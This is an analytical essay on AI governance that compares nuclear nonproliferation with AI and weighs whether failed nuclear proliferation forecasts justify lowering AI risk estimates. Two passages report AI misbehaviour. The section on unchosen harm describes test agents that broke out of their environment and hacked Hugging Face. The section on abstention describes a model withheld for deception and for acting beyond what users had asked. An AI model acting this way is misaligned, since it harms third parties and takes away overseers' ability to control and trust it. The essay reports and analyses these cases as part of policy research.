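A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few facilities can make. The nearest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip. Like bomb fuel, chips have both civilian and military uses, are expensive to produce and come in quantities an inspector can count. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and it relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML.

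*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes building a nonproliferation system on this industry. The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips in October 2022, and some allies later joined. The paper treats these controls as the start of such a system. The nuclear model is Article III of the NPT, which allows exports of nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that comply with international safeguards. The AI version would combine chip controls with domestic regulation and an international agency like the IAEA. One aim is to keep developers from training the most advanced AI systems in states where those systems are more likely to be unsafe or insecure.

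*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) draws on a different part of the NPT, the bargain that gave states access to peaceful nuclear technology if they renounced the bomb and accepted inspections. The paper applies this idea of conditional access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the developer has published their weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The bargain is hard to copy because a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded, whereas suppliers could stop sending reactor fuel to a state that broke the rules.

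The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn reject nuclear nonproliferation as a model for AI in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that nonproliferation is essentially an export cartel, and that a cartel works only if it controls something nobody can get elsewhere. They think chips don't meet that condition. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms can partly make up for weaker hardware. Export controls therefore gain time, and governments have to decide how to use it. If open models slightly behind the leaders are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, controlling the best chips achieves even less.

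Chip controls leak, but nuclear controls leaked too. The bigger difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that someone who steals or downloads a trained model has the finished product and needs only enough computers to run it. Libya, by contrast, bought an enrichment plant and a bomb design and still never built a bomb.

Falling costs would make control even harder. Suppose better algorithms and cheaper computing cut the cost of reaching a given level of ability tenfold each year. A model that cost $300 million to train would cost $300,000 three years later, which many private groups could afford. By contrast, Hymans found that nuclear projects became slower over time.

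Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, predicts in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that open models will increasingly approach today's frontier and become broadly available. He wants mandatory safety rules for the few laboratories with the most capable systems, but he does not want those rules to become a policy against open weights. So even a company that asks for regulation at the frontier is not asking governments to stop the spread of less capable models.

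Chip controls thus affect who has the best model more than who eventually has a model of a given strength. A model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after better models appear, so the controls may only delay that danger. They are more useful if the main danger is losing control of the world's most capable system, because its developer probably needs the most chips.

### Verification

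Nuclear inspectors track declared material through each facility and use seals, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images to check that none is missing. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, they plan routine visits based on the type of facility and how much material it holds and processes. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way, but chips aren't radioactive, so radiation detectors at borders can't find them. Inspectors who found every chip would still have to determine what the chips were computing.

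*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers what an agreement to limit AI development might require, such as capping computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below some threshold on tests of its ability to do AI research. Inspectors could test the model themselves and train it further to bring out abilities that ordinary testing misses. But according to the paper, nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do. A low test score shows only that the testers did not find an ability, whereas weighing and sampling can show that a container holds no more than a certain amount of plutonium.

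As a second line of defense, the paper suggests preventing the spread of AI systems that could automate the forbidden research. Under most plausible agreements, a violator would need both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model, so governments could stop the violation by controlling either one.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, describes a more hopeful argument by a researcher named Baker that verification for AI might be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have overcome, provided governments focus on hardware and develop the methods and institutions in advance. That may be right, since nuclear inspection also had serious failures, as in Iraq, and improved afterwards. But Baker is describing a system that governments could build, and no international agency yet inspects AI development in this way.

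Governments have not consistently asked for verification. In November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and the French, Dutch and Canadian governments published English versions of it within a day of one another. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) list verification among the areas that urgently need results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word from the same sentence.

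### A visible threshold

A nuclear test is hard to mistake for anything else. Other governments can detect it with their own instruments, and it can prompt them to act, as exporters did after India's test in 1974. A cautious government can also build reactors and train physicists but stop short of testing a weapon, and its neighbors can see that it has not tested one. Testing is an imperfect threshold, since Israel built an arsenal without an open test, but it helped governments agree on what they were trying to prevent.

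AI has no agreed equivalent of a nuclear test. Horowitz and Kahn point out that even an old and crude bomb transforms a state's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that a superintelligence might be different if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. If AI's value does rise gradually, no single advance will look important enough to provoke the kind of response that followed India's test.

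AI companies have set capability thresholds of their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found such thresholds in nine companies' policies, though each policy takes its own approach. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because Astra had reached that level, OpenAI's policy required stronger safeguards.

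OpenAI released the model that same week, after earlier delays for safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The release may have been reasonable if the safeguards were good enough. But OpenAI had set the threshold, judged when Astra crossed it and decided what should follow. A rival could have set a different threshold, and outsiders knew Astra had crossed this one because OpenAI told them.

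### What abstaining costs

Most states gave up little by forgoing the bomb, which has few military uses and no commercial ones, whereas AI is useful in most industries. In Solingen's account, trade-minded leaders avoided the bomb, but their interest in trade gives them strong reason to want AI and so favors its spread.

But a state that renounced nuclear weapons could keep its power reactors, and a developer can likewise withhold one dangerous model while selling others. OpenAI did this in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray 2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

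The decision is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a product for safety, but weaker evidence that one would give up a capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the next version, appeared only seven weeks later. If the new version was safer, the delay served its purpose, but the company lost only weeks. South Korea and Taiwan, by contrast, gave up pursuing nuclear weapons and have gone without them ever since.

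*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold when it published the account on 18 August. The company reported that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", and it estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. A company that accepts such burdens is showing real restraint, but a less careful competitor can avoid them.

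### Who has to abstain

Frontier AI has few developers, which favors restraint. Lehane writes of a "handful of well-resourced laboratories", fewer than the number of states that could have built a bomb in the 1960s. These companies have known locations, need expensive equipment and must obey the laws of the countries where they work.

The nuclear record is less encouraging than it first appears, because nonproliferation required states without the bomb to remain without it while the two leading nuclear states kept building. If the danger comes from the most advanced AI, the leading developers are the ones who need to hold back, so arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer parallel than the NPT. Arms control slowed their buildup but came much too late to prevent it.

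The superpowers cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else, and the leading AI powers may have a similar interest in keeping dangerous models away from terrorists. Those powers have less reason to limit themselves, since each may fear that the other will gain a decisive lead. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did take part in the discussions.

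A very large number of actors can use models that are behind the frontier. A threat of sanctions can change the plans of a government that depends on American trade, but it would do little to deter an anonymous person with a downloaded model. Mismanagement, which ruined many nuclear projects, wouldn't prevent much misuse either, since a dictator whose engineers cannot train a leading model can still use somebody else's.

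### Norms and promises

There are signs of a norm of caution in AI, and they grew stronger in 2026. OpenAI's August pause and its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra are the clearest actions by a single company. In the Paris Call, developers promised to disclose their models' known risks and to create ways to shut the models down, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to share information about serious incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

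Support for the declaration grew quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada listed six states and ten companies and said the statement was still open to endorsements. The next day, Government.nl listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI. But the promises leave signatories a good deal of discretion. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories set no common limits on risk. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA complained the declaration lacks teeth.

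On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). His proposed Manchester Compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The government hopes to secure agreement in 2027, during its presidency of the G20 group of large economies. It is putting that ahead of a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so the compact has no domestic legislation behind it for now.

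Some binding rules exist. OpenAI (2026) has published a framework explaining how it meets emerging legal requirements, including a California law on transparency in frontier AI and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. These rules apply in particular places and do not set a global limit on what developers may build. Lehane acknowledges that frontier laboratories still largely set their own rules, and calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

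Rules that companies set for themselves can also depend on what their rivals do. In its 2025 safety framework, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. A neighbor's bomb put similar pressure on states, but regional treaties assured some of them that their neighbors would not build one, and AI companies have nothing comparable. The journalist Jasper Jackson credits OpenAI for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, but argues that a private company should not decide whether the public gets a potentially dangerous product (Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

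None of this shows that the AI norm will fail. A critic who judged the NPT by its weak first years would have underestimated it. But the nuclear norm formed after Hiroshima, and people are easier to persuade once they have seen a catastrophe than when they have only read a forecast of one. OpenAI's August pause fits this pattern on a small scale, because it followed an actual break-in.

### Harm that nobody chose

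In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported that September. The damage was nowhere near a catastrophe, but no person had decided to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI did not find out until a week after the hack, according to Fortune (2026). TechSpot reported that OpenAI was one of several companies whose agents had hacked other organizations.

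The restraints that kept most states from building or using nuclear weapons worked by influencing people's decisions. A government that fears sanctions can decide against a weapons program, and a captain can decide not to fire a torpedo.

Misuse of AI, like the building of nuclear weapons, depends on choice. Someone has to want to make a pathogen or attack a power grid, and many people who could will choose not to, out of decency or fear of punishment. A forecaster who assumes that everyone with a dangerous model will misuse it repeats the mistake of those who assumed that every capable state would build the bomb.

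Good intentions and the threat of retaliation do little to prevent accidents or loss of control, because the operator doesn't want the harm in either case. In an accident, a system does damage while its operator is using it for a legitimate purpose. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct the system or shut it down. Both risks would remain even if every user of AI were as reluctant to do harm as the Swedish government was to build a bomb.

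People can still prevent such harm, but they have to act earlier, when they decide whether to train a system, connect it to the internet or keep it running. Restraint at that stage is harder than forgoing a bomb because a developer may mistakenly believe that a system is safe, whereas a government that ordered a nuclear weapon knew it was ordering a weapon. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

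Developers therefore also need technical safeguards that work when their judgment fails. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has expanded its automated monitoring and now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. That would be much faster than a week. Whether it will be fast enough for more capable systems is an engineering problem, and the history of why governments gave up the bomb can't help much with it.

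### The restraints compared

In the table, "partial" means a restraint covers some developers or dangers but not others. The last column shows where informed people disagree about each entry.

| Restraint | For AI | Reason | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input that outsiders can watch | Partial | Few companies make the best chips, but smuggling, better algorithms and copied weights weaken control | Yes. Advocates see the basis of a lasting system, while critics think controls only buy time |
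| Visible threshold | Absent | Each company sets and applies its own | Partly. Superintelligence might provide one, but perhaps too late |
| Low cost of abstaining | Absent | AI is useful throughout the economy | Yes. Withholding one dangerous model may cost little |
| Few actors, open to pressure | Partial | A handful of companies lead, but anyone can run an open-weight model | Little |
| Cooperation between leading powers | Absent | Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call, and no common limit binds both | Little, though talks continue |
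| Difficulty of the work | Partial | Training a leading model is hard, but running a copy is much easier | Little |
| Verification | Absent | No international agency inspects AI development, and tests cannot show the most a model can do | Yes. Some researchers think inspecting hardware could work |
| Norms | Partial | Companies have paused voluntarily and governments have signed declarations, without common limits | Yes. The promises may grow stronger or give way to competition |
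| Harm requires someone's decision | Partial | True of misuse, but not of accidents or loss of control | The distinction is not, but the likelihood of a catastrophic loss of control is |

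## How far the record justifies lowering AI risk estimates

The estimates that a sceptic might want to lower come mostly from surveys and forecasting contests. The most elaborate contest was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier contests) and 89 experts in various fields spent about four months trying to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and wrote up the results on AI with Rose Hadshar. Participants estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would kill more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median was 2.13 percent and the AI experts' was 12 percent. The question leaves out other possible AI catastrophes, such as a future in which most people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs.

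Those medians are four years old. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has the newest figures for the same threshold, from a panel surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert sees a 2 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a 10 percent chance if by then it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

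### Dividing by the nuclear error

The simplest way to discount today's estimate is to divide it by the factor by which an earlier forecast was too high. Kennedy's figures implied 11 to 16 new nuclear states by 1975, but three appeared, so the figures were too high by a factor of 3.7 to 5.3. Dividing the experts' 12 percent by those factors gives 2.3 to 3.3 percent, close to the superforecasters' undiscounted estimate.

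Using other nuclear forecasts gives very different results. The table applies each forecast's error to the experts' 2022 median, the 2026 median for rapid progress and the superforecasters' median.

| Nuclear forecast | Too high by a factor of | 12% becomes | 10% becomes | 2.13% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaton in 1966, for 1995 | 9 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.24% |
| Kennedy, for 1975 | 3.7–5.3 | 2.3–3.3% | 1.9–2.7% | 0.40–0.58% |
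| McNamara's list, at its 1973 deadline | 4 | 3% | 2.5% | 0.53% |
| McNamara's list, counting later arrivals | 2 | 6% | 5% | 1.1% |
| Tetlock's experts, over 25 years | 1.3 | 9% | 7.5% | 1.6% |
| CIA, June 1963 | 1 | 12% | 10% | 2.1% |
| National Intelligence Estimate, October 1964 | 0.5 | 24% | 20% | 4.3% |

Adjusting for the record of McNamara's list alone would lower the 12 percent AI risk estimate to 6 percent if India and South Africa count as late hits, or to 3 percent if they count as misses. AI forecasts have the same timing problem, since a catastrophe in 2110 would make a forecast for 2100 look like a false alarm. The record of Tetlock's experts is the closest match to the AI estimates because they gave probabilities, while Kennedy and McNamara gave numbers of states. Correcting for the experts' error would lower the estimate only to 9 percent.

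Dividing a probability also goes wrong when the estimate is high. A fourfold discount would reduce even certainty of catastrophe to 25 percent, so no evidence could justify a higher figure. Dividing the odds avoids this. An estimate of 12 percent means odds of 12 to 88, and a quarter of that is 3 to 88, or 3.3 percent. An estimate of 80 percent means odds of 80 to 20, and a quarter of that is 20 to 20, or 50 percent, whereas dividing the probability would give 20 percent.

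Lowering AI risk estimates because nuclear forecasts failed could also subtract the same doubt twice. According to Hadshar, some teams in the tournament argued for low figures because past forecasts of advanced AI had done badly, and because they expected people to defend themselves and regulation to work. In the 2026 survey, the median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could happen. Kennedy described what would follow if negotiations failed, but these forecasters tried to allow for what governments will do, so their figures already include part of the correction that his needed.

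Forecasters disagree by much more than any of these discounts. In a separate project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. A fourfold discount would lower the first figure to 5 percent, still about 40 times the second.

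### From a count of states to a single event

A forecast of how many states will build the bomb is in effect a sum of probabilities. Someone who gives each of 16 states a 75 percent chance expects 12 new nuclear states. If only three appear, the average probability should have been about 19 percent. The error is visible because the forecast covered 16 states. A forecast of AI catastrophe covers a single event, and its outcome would not show whether 12 percent or 3 percent had been the better estimate.

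Nuclear forecasters went wrong when they inferred what states would do from what states could do. Their error carries over to an AI estimate only if the estimate contains the same step and AI forecasters overestimated there by a similar proportion. An estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes this easy to check, because he broke it into parts. As Hadshar sets them out, he saw a 65 percent chance that it would become possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems of a powerful, potentially dangerous kind, and an 80 percent chance of strong incentives to build and use them. He gave a 40 percent chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than attractive ones that seek power in unintended ways, and a 65 percent chance that some of those systems would then do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion worth. The product is about 14 percent.

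Only the step about incentives resembles the mistake that pessimists made about Sweden. If Carlsmith's 80 percent estimate for that step were four times too high, the correct figure would be 20 percent and the product would fall to 3.4 percent. But companies already compete to build and sell more capable systems, so this is one of the harder steps to doubt. The proliferation forecasts had no counterpart to the step about whether engineers can make such systems safe, so their failure is no reason to change that estimate.

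A critic could still discount the part of the risk that depends on how many people obtain a dangerous ability and choose to use it. Suppose half of the experts' 12 percent comes from such misuse and half from developers losing control of their own systems. Dividing the misuse portion by four reduces it from 6 percent to 1.5, which brings the total to 7.5 percent. The same discount brings the total to 9.75 percent if misuse accounts for a quarter of the risk, and to 3 percent only if misuse accounts for all of it.

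Nobody has measured the true split, but the 2026 survey offers a hint. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how a much smaller AI disaster might happen, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. They named people deliberately using AI as a weapon less often. Many evidently expect harm that no one intends, at least on that scale.

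### Other reference classes

The nuclear forecasts are only one starting point. Freitas-Groff collected several others in 2023 and used each to estimate the chance that superhuman AI would cause human extinction within fifty years. These figures should be lower than the tournament's figures for catastrophe, defined as the death of a tenth of humanity, because extinction is a much narrower outcome.

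| Reference class | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| New species much more capable than earlier ones | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Freitas-Groff gives most weight to the class of newly dominant species, because the fear of AI often rests on what humans did to other animals. About half of all species of large animals died out shortly after people reached their part of the world. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff could tell, the other seven have not wiped out any species. Dividing by eight gives about 6 percent, and dividing by the roughly 450 species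 of primate gives 0.1 percent. Carlsmith similarly pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

This class also requires a guess about how fast an AI would act. A biological species does little damage in its first fifty years, so an AI that moved at the same pace would drive almost nothing extinct in that time. If the amount of computation matters more than the number of years, an AI could do everything that humans have done within fifty years. Freitas-Groff gives the two assumptions equal weight.

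The reference class of known extinction threats gives the lowest risk estimates. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they know how often asteroids of various sizes strike, and they can make rough estimates for exploding stars and biological attacks. Freitas-Groff suspects that this benchmark is too low for AI, because it is hard to kill everyone by accident, but an AI system pursuing a goal might do it on purpose. The class also leaves out dangers that nobody has found a way to measure, such as AI.

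Different ways of combining the classes put the chance of extinction from AI by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six. They put the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control between 5 and 60 percent. Freitas-Groff notes that the probability of an AI catastrophe, defined to include permanent loss of power, should fall between these two ranges. The resulting range is too wide to show whether the tournament's 12 percent was too high or too low.

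### Why the starting assumption decides the answer

The figures for threatening inventions deserve a closer look, because they come nearest to the popular argument that technology has never ended the world before. Freitas-Groff uses a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about an unknown rate with two numbers, *a* and *b*. They work like imaginary past cases, *a* of them in which the event happened and *b* in which it did not. After *n* real cases and *k* real events, the estimated chance that the event happens next time is

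(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

The Jeffreys prior sets *a* and *b* to 0.5 each, which gives a starting extinction chance of 50 percent. Ten harmless inventions lower it to 0.5/11, or 4.5 percent.

Someone else might assume that inventions very rarely threaten everyone, and set *a* to 0.01 and *b* to 0.99. That person's estimate starts at 1 percent and falls to 0.01/11, or 0.09 percent, after the same ten inventions. The two people's estimates differ by a factor of 50 both before and after they consider the record. Because *k* is zero, the numerator is just *a*, which each person chose before looking at the record.

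This would not happen if the event had sometimes occurred. Suppose three of ten inventions had transformed society, and the question were whether another would. The first person would say 3.5/11, or 32 percent, and the second 3.01/11, or 27 percent. They would nearly agree, despite starting far apart. Freitas-Groff draws the same contrast, considering the estimates for transformation fairly informative but suggesting that those for extinction be treated as an upper limit. The extinction estimates start from even odds and ignore everything else people know, including how long humanity has survived.

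Ten harmless inventions also rule out very little by themselves. If each had carried a 37 percent chance of extinction, humanity would still have had a 1 percent chance of surviving all ten. Sceptics who cite the clean record and people who use the Jeffreys prior to argue for a risk of several percent are therefore both mostly restating an earlier belief about how dangerous inventions are.

### Whether AI has a reference class at all

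Narayanan and Kapoor think all such comparisons fail, because a reference class is only as good as the similarity between the process that produced the past cases and the process that will produce the new one. They call extinction from AI "an event like no other", although the difference is one of degree. They argue that animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

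If this objection is sound, it also applies to lowering AI risk estimates because of nuclear history, since that is an inference from past cases too. A sceptic could reply that the discount is based on the record of forecasters, not events, and that people who worry about dangerous technology may be much the same in any decade. But Narayanan and Kapoor answer this too. They imagine someone with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. The record would not make the prediction credible, because skill at one kind of forecast need not extend to another. By the same reasoning, the failure of forecasts about governments need not mean that forecasts about AI will fail too.

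Errors about very small risks also barely show up in records of past forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, and the other never goes below 1 percent. The first is better, but their forecasts differ only on rare events, and only slightly. Telling them apart with 95 percent confidence would take on the order of a hundred million scored forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier score. The nuclear record contains far fewer. Researchers can use it to detect errors about events with a chance of 10 or 20 percent, which are common enough to count, but not to determine whether a risk estimated at 1 percent is really one in a million.

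Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI risk estimates are too high, for reasons that do not depend on a reference class. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then work among others who agree. In some circles, a high estimate has become a sign of commitment. Forecasters who expect logarithmic scoring may also give higher estimates when they are unsure. These are reasonable grounds for lowering the estimates somewhat, but they do not show by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They set these aside because they find them less persuasive and because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom must justify their numbers. That is a defensible rule for governments, but it is not evidence that the risk is low.

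### Choosing between classes

With so many reference classes available, people can easily pick one that supports the view they already hold. Those worried about AI can cite the extinction of the mammoths, and others can cite Kennedy's failed forecast of nuclear proliferation. Freitas-Groff thinks it is at least useful to see which classes a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low risk estimate. A few criteria would further narrow the choice of classes.

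A reference class should have a membership rule that a stranger could apply without knowing the outcomes. Proliferation forecasts have such a rule, but threatening inventions do not, since one person could count ten and another a hundred. As Narayanan and Kapoor insist, the process that produced the past cases should also resemble the one that would produce the new case. Proliferation forecasts meet this standard for the spread of AI among governments and criminals, but not for a loss of control over AI. New species meet it only loosely, since developers design AI systems and test them before release, and nobody did this with humans.

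The reference class should also count the right outcome, which here is the end of humanity. Asteroid estimates concern that outcome, but proliferation forecasts concern how many states will have nuclear weapons. The outcome a class counts should also have happened at least a few times, because otherwise the starting assumption determines the estimate, as it does for inventions.

No reference class meets all of these standards, but different classes fail in different ways, which is the reason to use several at once. The standards still count against lowering AI risk estimates based on nuclear forecasts while ignoring forecasts about AI. AI forecasts concern the right technology, many come from the same people who estimate the risk, and enough have reached their deadlines for researchers to score them.

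### How well people have forecast AI

In the first years that their predictions were scored, forecasters mostly underestimated AI capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes contests that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which results on tests such as MATH, a set of competition math problems, far exceeded what both AI experts and superforecasters expected. By the second year the AI experts had adjusted, but the superforecasters still guessed too low.

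The 2022 tournament had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Across four questions about AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. The largest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, however, so they did not underestimate progress in general. They expected that by 2024 machines would be removing at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they were.

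More recent forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, most of them fairly new to the field.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
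| Repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Three-quarters of these respondents thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that highly capable AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. If worried people generally exaggerate, these respondents' forecasts of AI progress should have been too high, but most were about right or too low.

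AI progress has been slower than some forecasts predicted and faster than others. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, has AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent over the course of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. But Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which reviewed ten of its author's own predictions in August, judged that AI was reaching milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had expected, with mathematics well ahead. She had given AI a 20 percent chance of organizing a wedding for 100 guests by the end of the year, and none had yet done so. She also warned that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which tends to favor machines.

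Expert panels also misjudged the pace of AI progress in the same year. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked for forecasts of the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, evaluators at METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

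None of this supports lowering risk estimates on the grounds that people expect too much of AI, and it suggests that the superforecasters' low figures rested partly on underestimating how soon capable AI would arrive. In a follow-up survey that Hadshar reports, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 percent, rising to 1 percent if AI able to replace human labor cheaply arrived by 2070. Together, the two answers imply that they gave such an arrival at most about a 23 percent chance. By spring 2026, superforecasters gave an 80 percent chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that such general AI existed, and a 50 percent chance that, if this happened, it would happen by 2047. Together, these imply a 40 percent chance by 2047. Using 40 percent instead of 23 would nearly double their estimate of extinction, from 0.225 percent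 to at least 0.4 percent. The calculation is rough, because the second survey asked only about non-physical work and the medians come from different groups.

However, capability is different from harm, and the record on harm is very thin. An older analysis at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found that users of the forecasting site Metaculus had underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated other signs of progress, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. The 421 respondents also overestimated public concern. They underestimated one official measure of danger: OpenAI raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to "high", which they had given a 30 percent chance. But that rating describes what a model could help someone do, so it can rise without any deaths.

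Accuracy on short-term questions has also favored neither side. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's answers against real events, superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, and accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. But in 2022 the tournament also rewarded people for predicting one another's answers, and those who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth on this measure gave a median estimate of 3 percent for a catastrophe by 2100, the same as a fourfold discount would give, though that group had only five people. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise advise anyone who must use the numbers to prefer the superforecasters' estimates.

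The first real test of forecasts about harm should come within a few years. In 2026 the median expert gave a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 percent chance, of an AI disaster by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Both groups placed a quarter of that probability before about the end of 2031, which implies a chance by then of about 16 percent for experts and 18 percent for superforecasters.

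Another panel was much more pessimistic. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts in late 2025, divided the dangers of AI into 24 kinds. For 18 of them, the experts saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within five years if current practice continued. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale intangible damage. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such event would be over 85 percent. The risks surely overlap, and intangible damage is a loose category, but the two panels' estimates are still hard to reconcile. If no large AI disaster happens by 2031, that will justify discounting the second panel's estimates, on much better evidence than Kennedy's press conference provides.

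### What a lower estimate would change

If a government accepts the full fourfold discount, it lowers the experts' estimate from 12 percent to 3. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, so a 3 percent chance of losing at least that many still means an expected loss of at least 24 million lives. The same discount lowers the superforecasters' estimate to about 0.5 percent, which means an expected loss of more than four million.

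Regulators of other dangers usually act on much smaller risks, but they rarely state a rule for a danger this large. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable and would normally require action to reduce it. An estimate of 12 percent by 2100, spread evenly from 2022, is less than 1 percent in five years, which is below that level even before any discount. But the study that IDM describes counts a million deaths as a catastrophe. If the tolerable chance shrinks in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 800 million is about 0.0125 percent in five years. The discounted estimate of 3 percent by 2100 is 0.19 percent in five years, or 15 times that limit, and the superforecasters' discounted figure also exceeds the limit.

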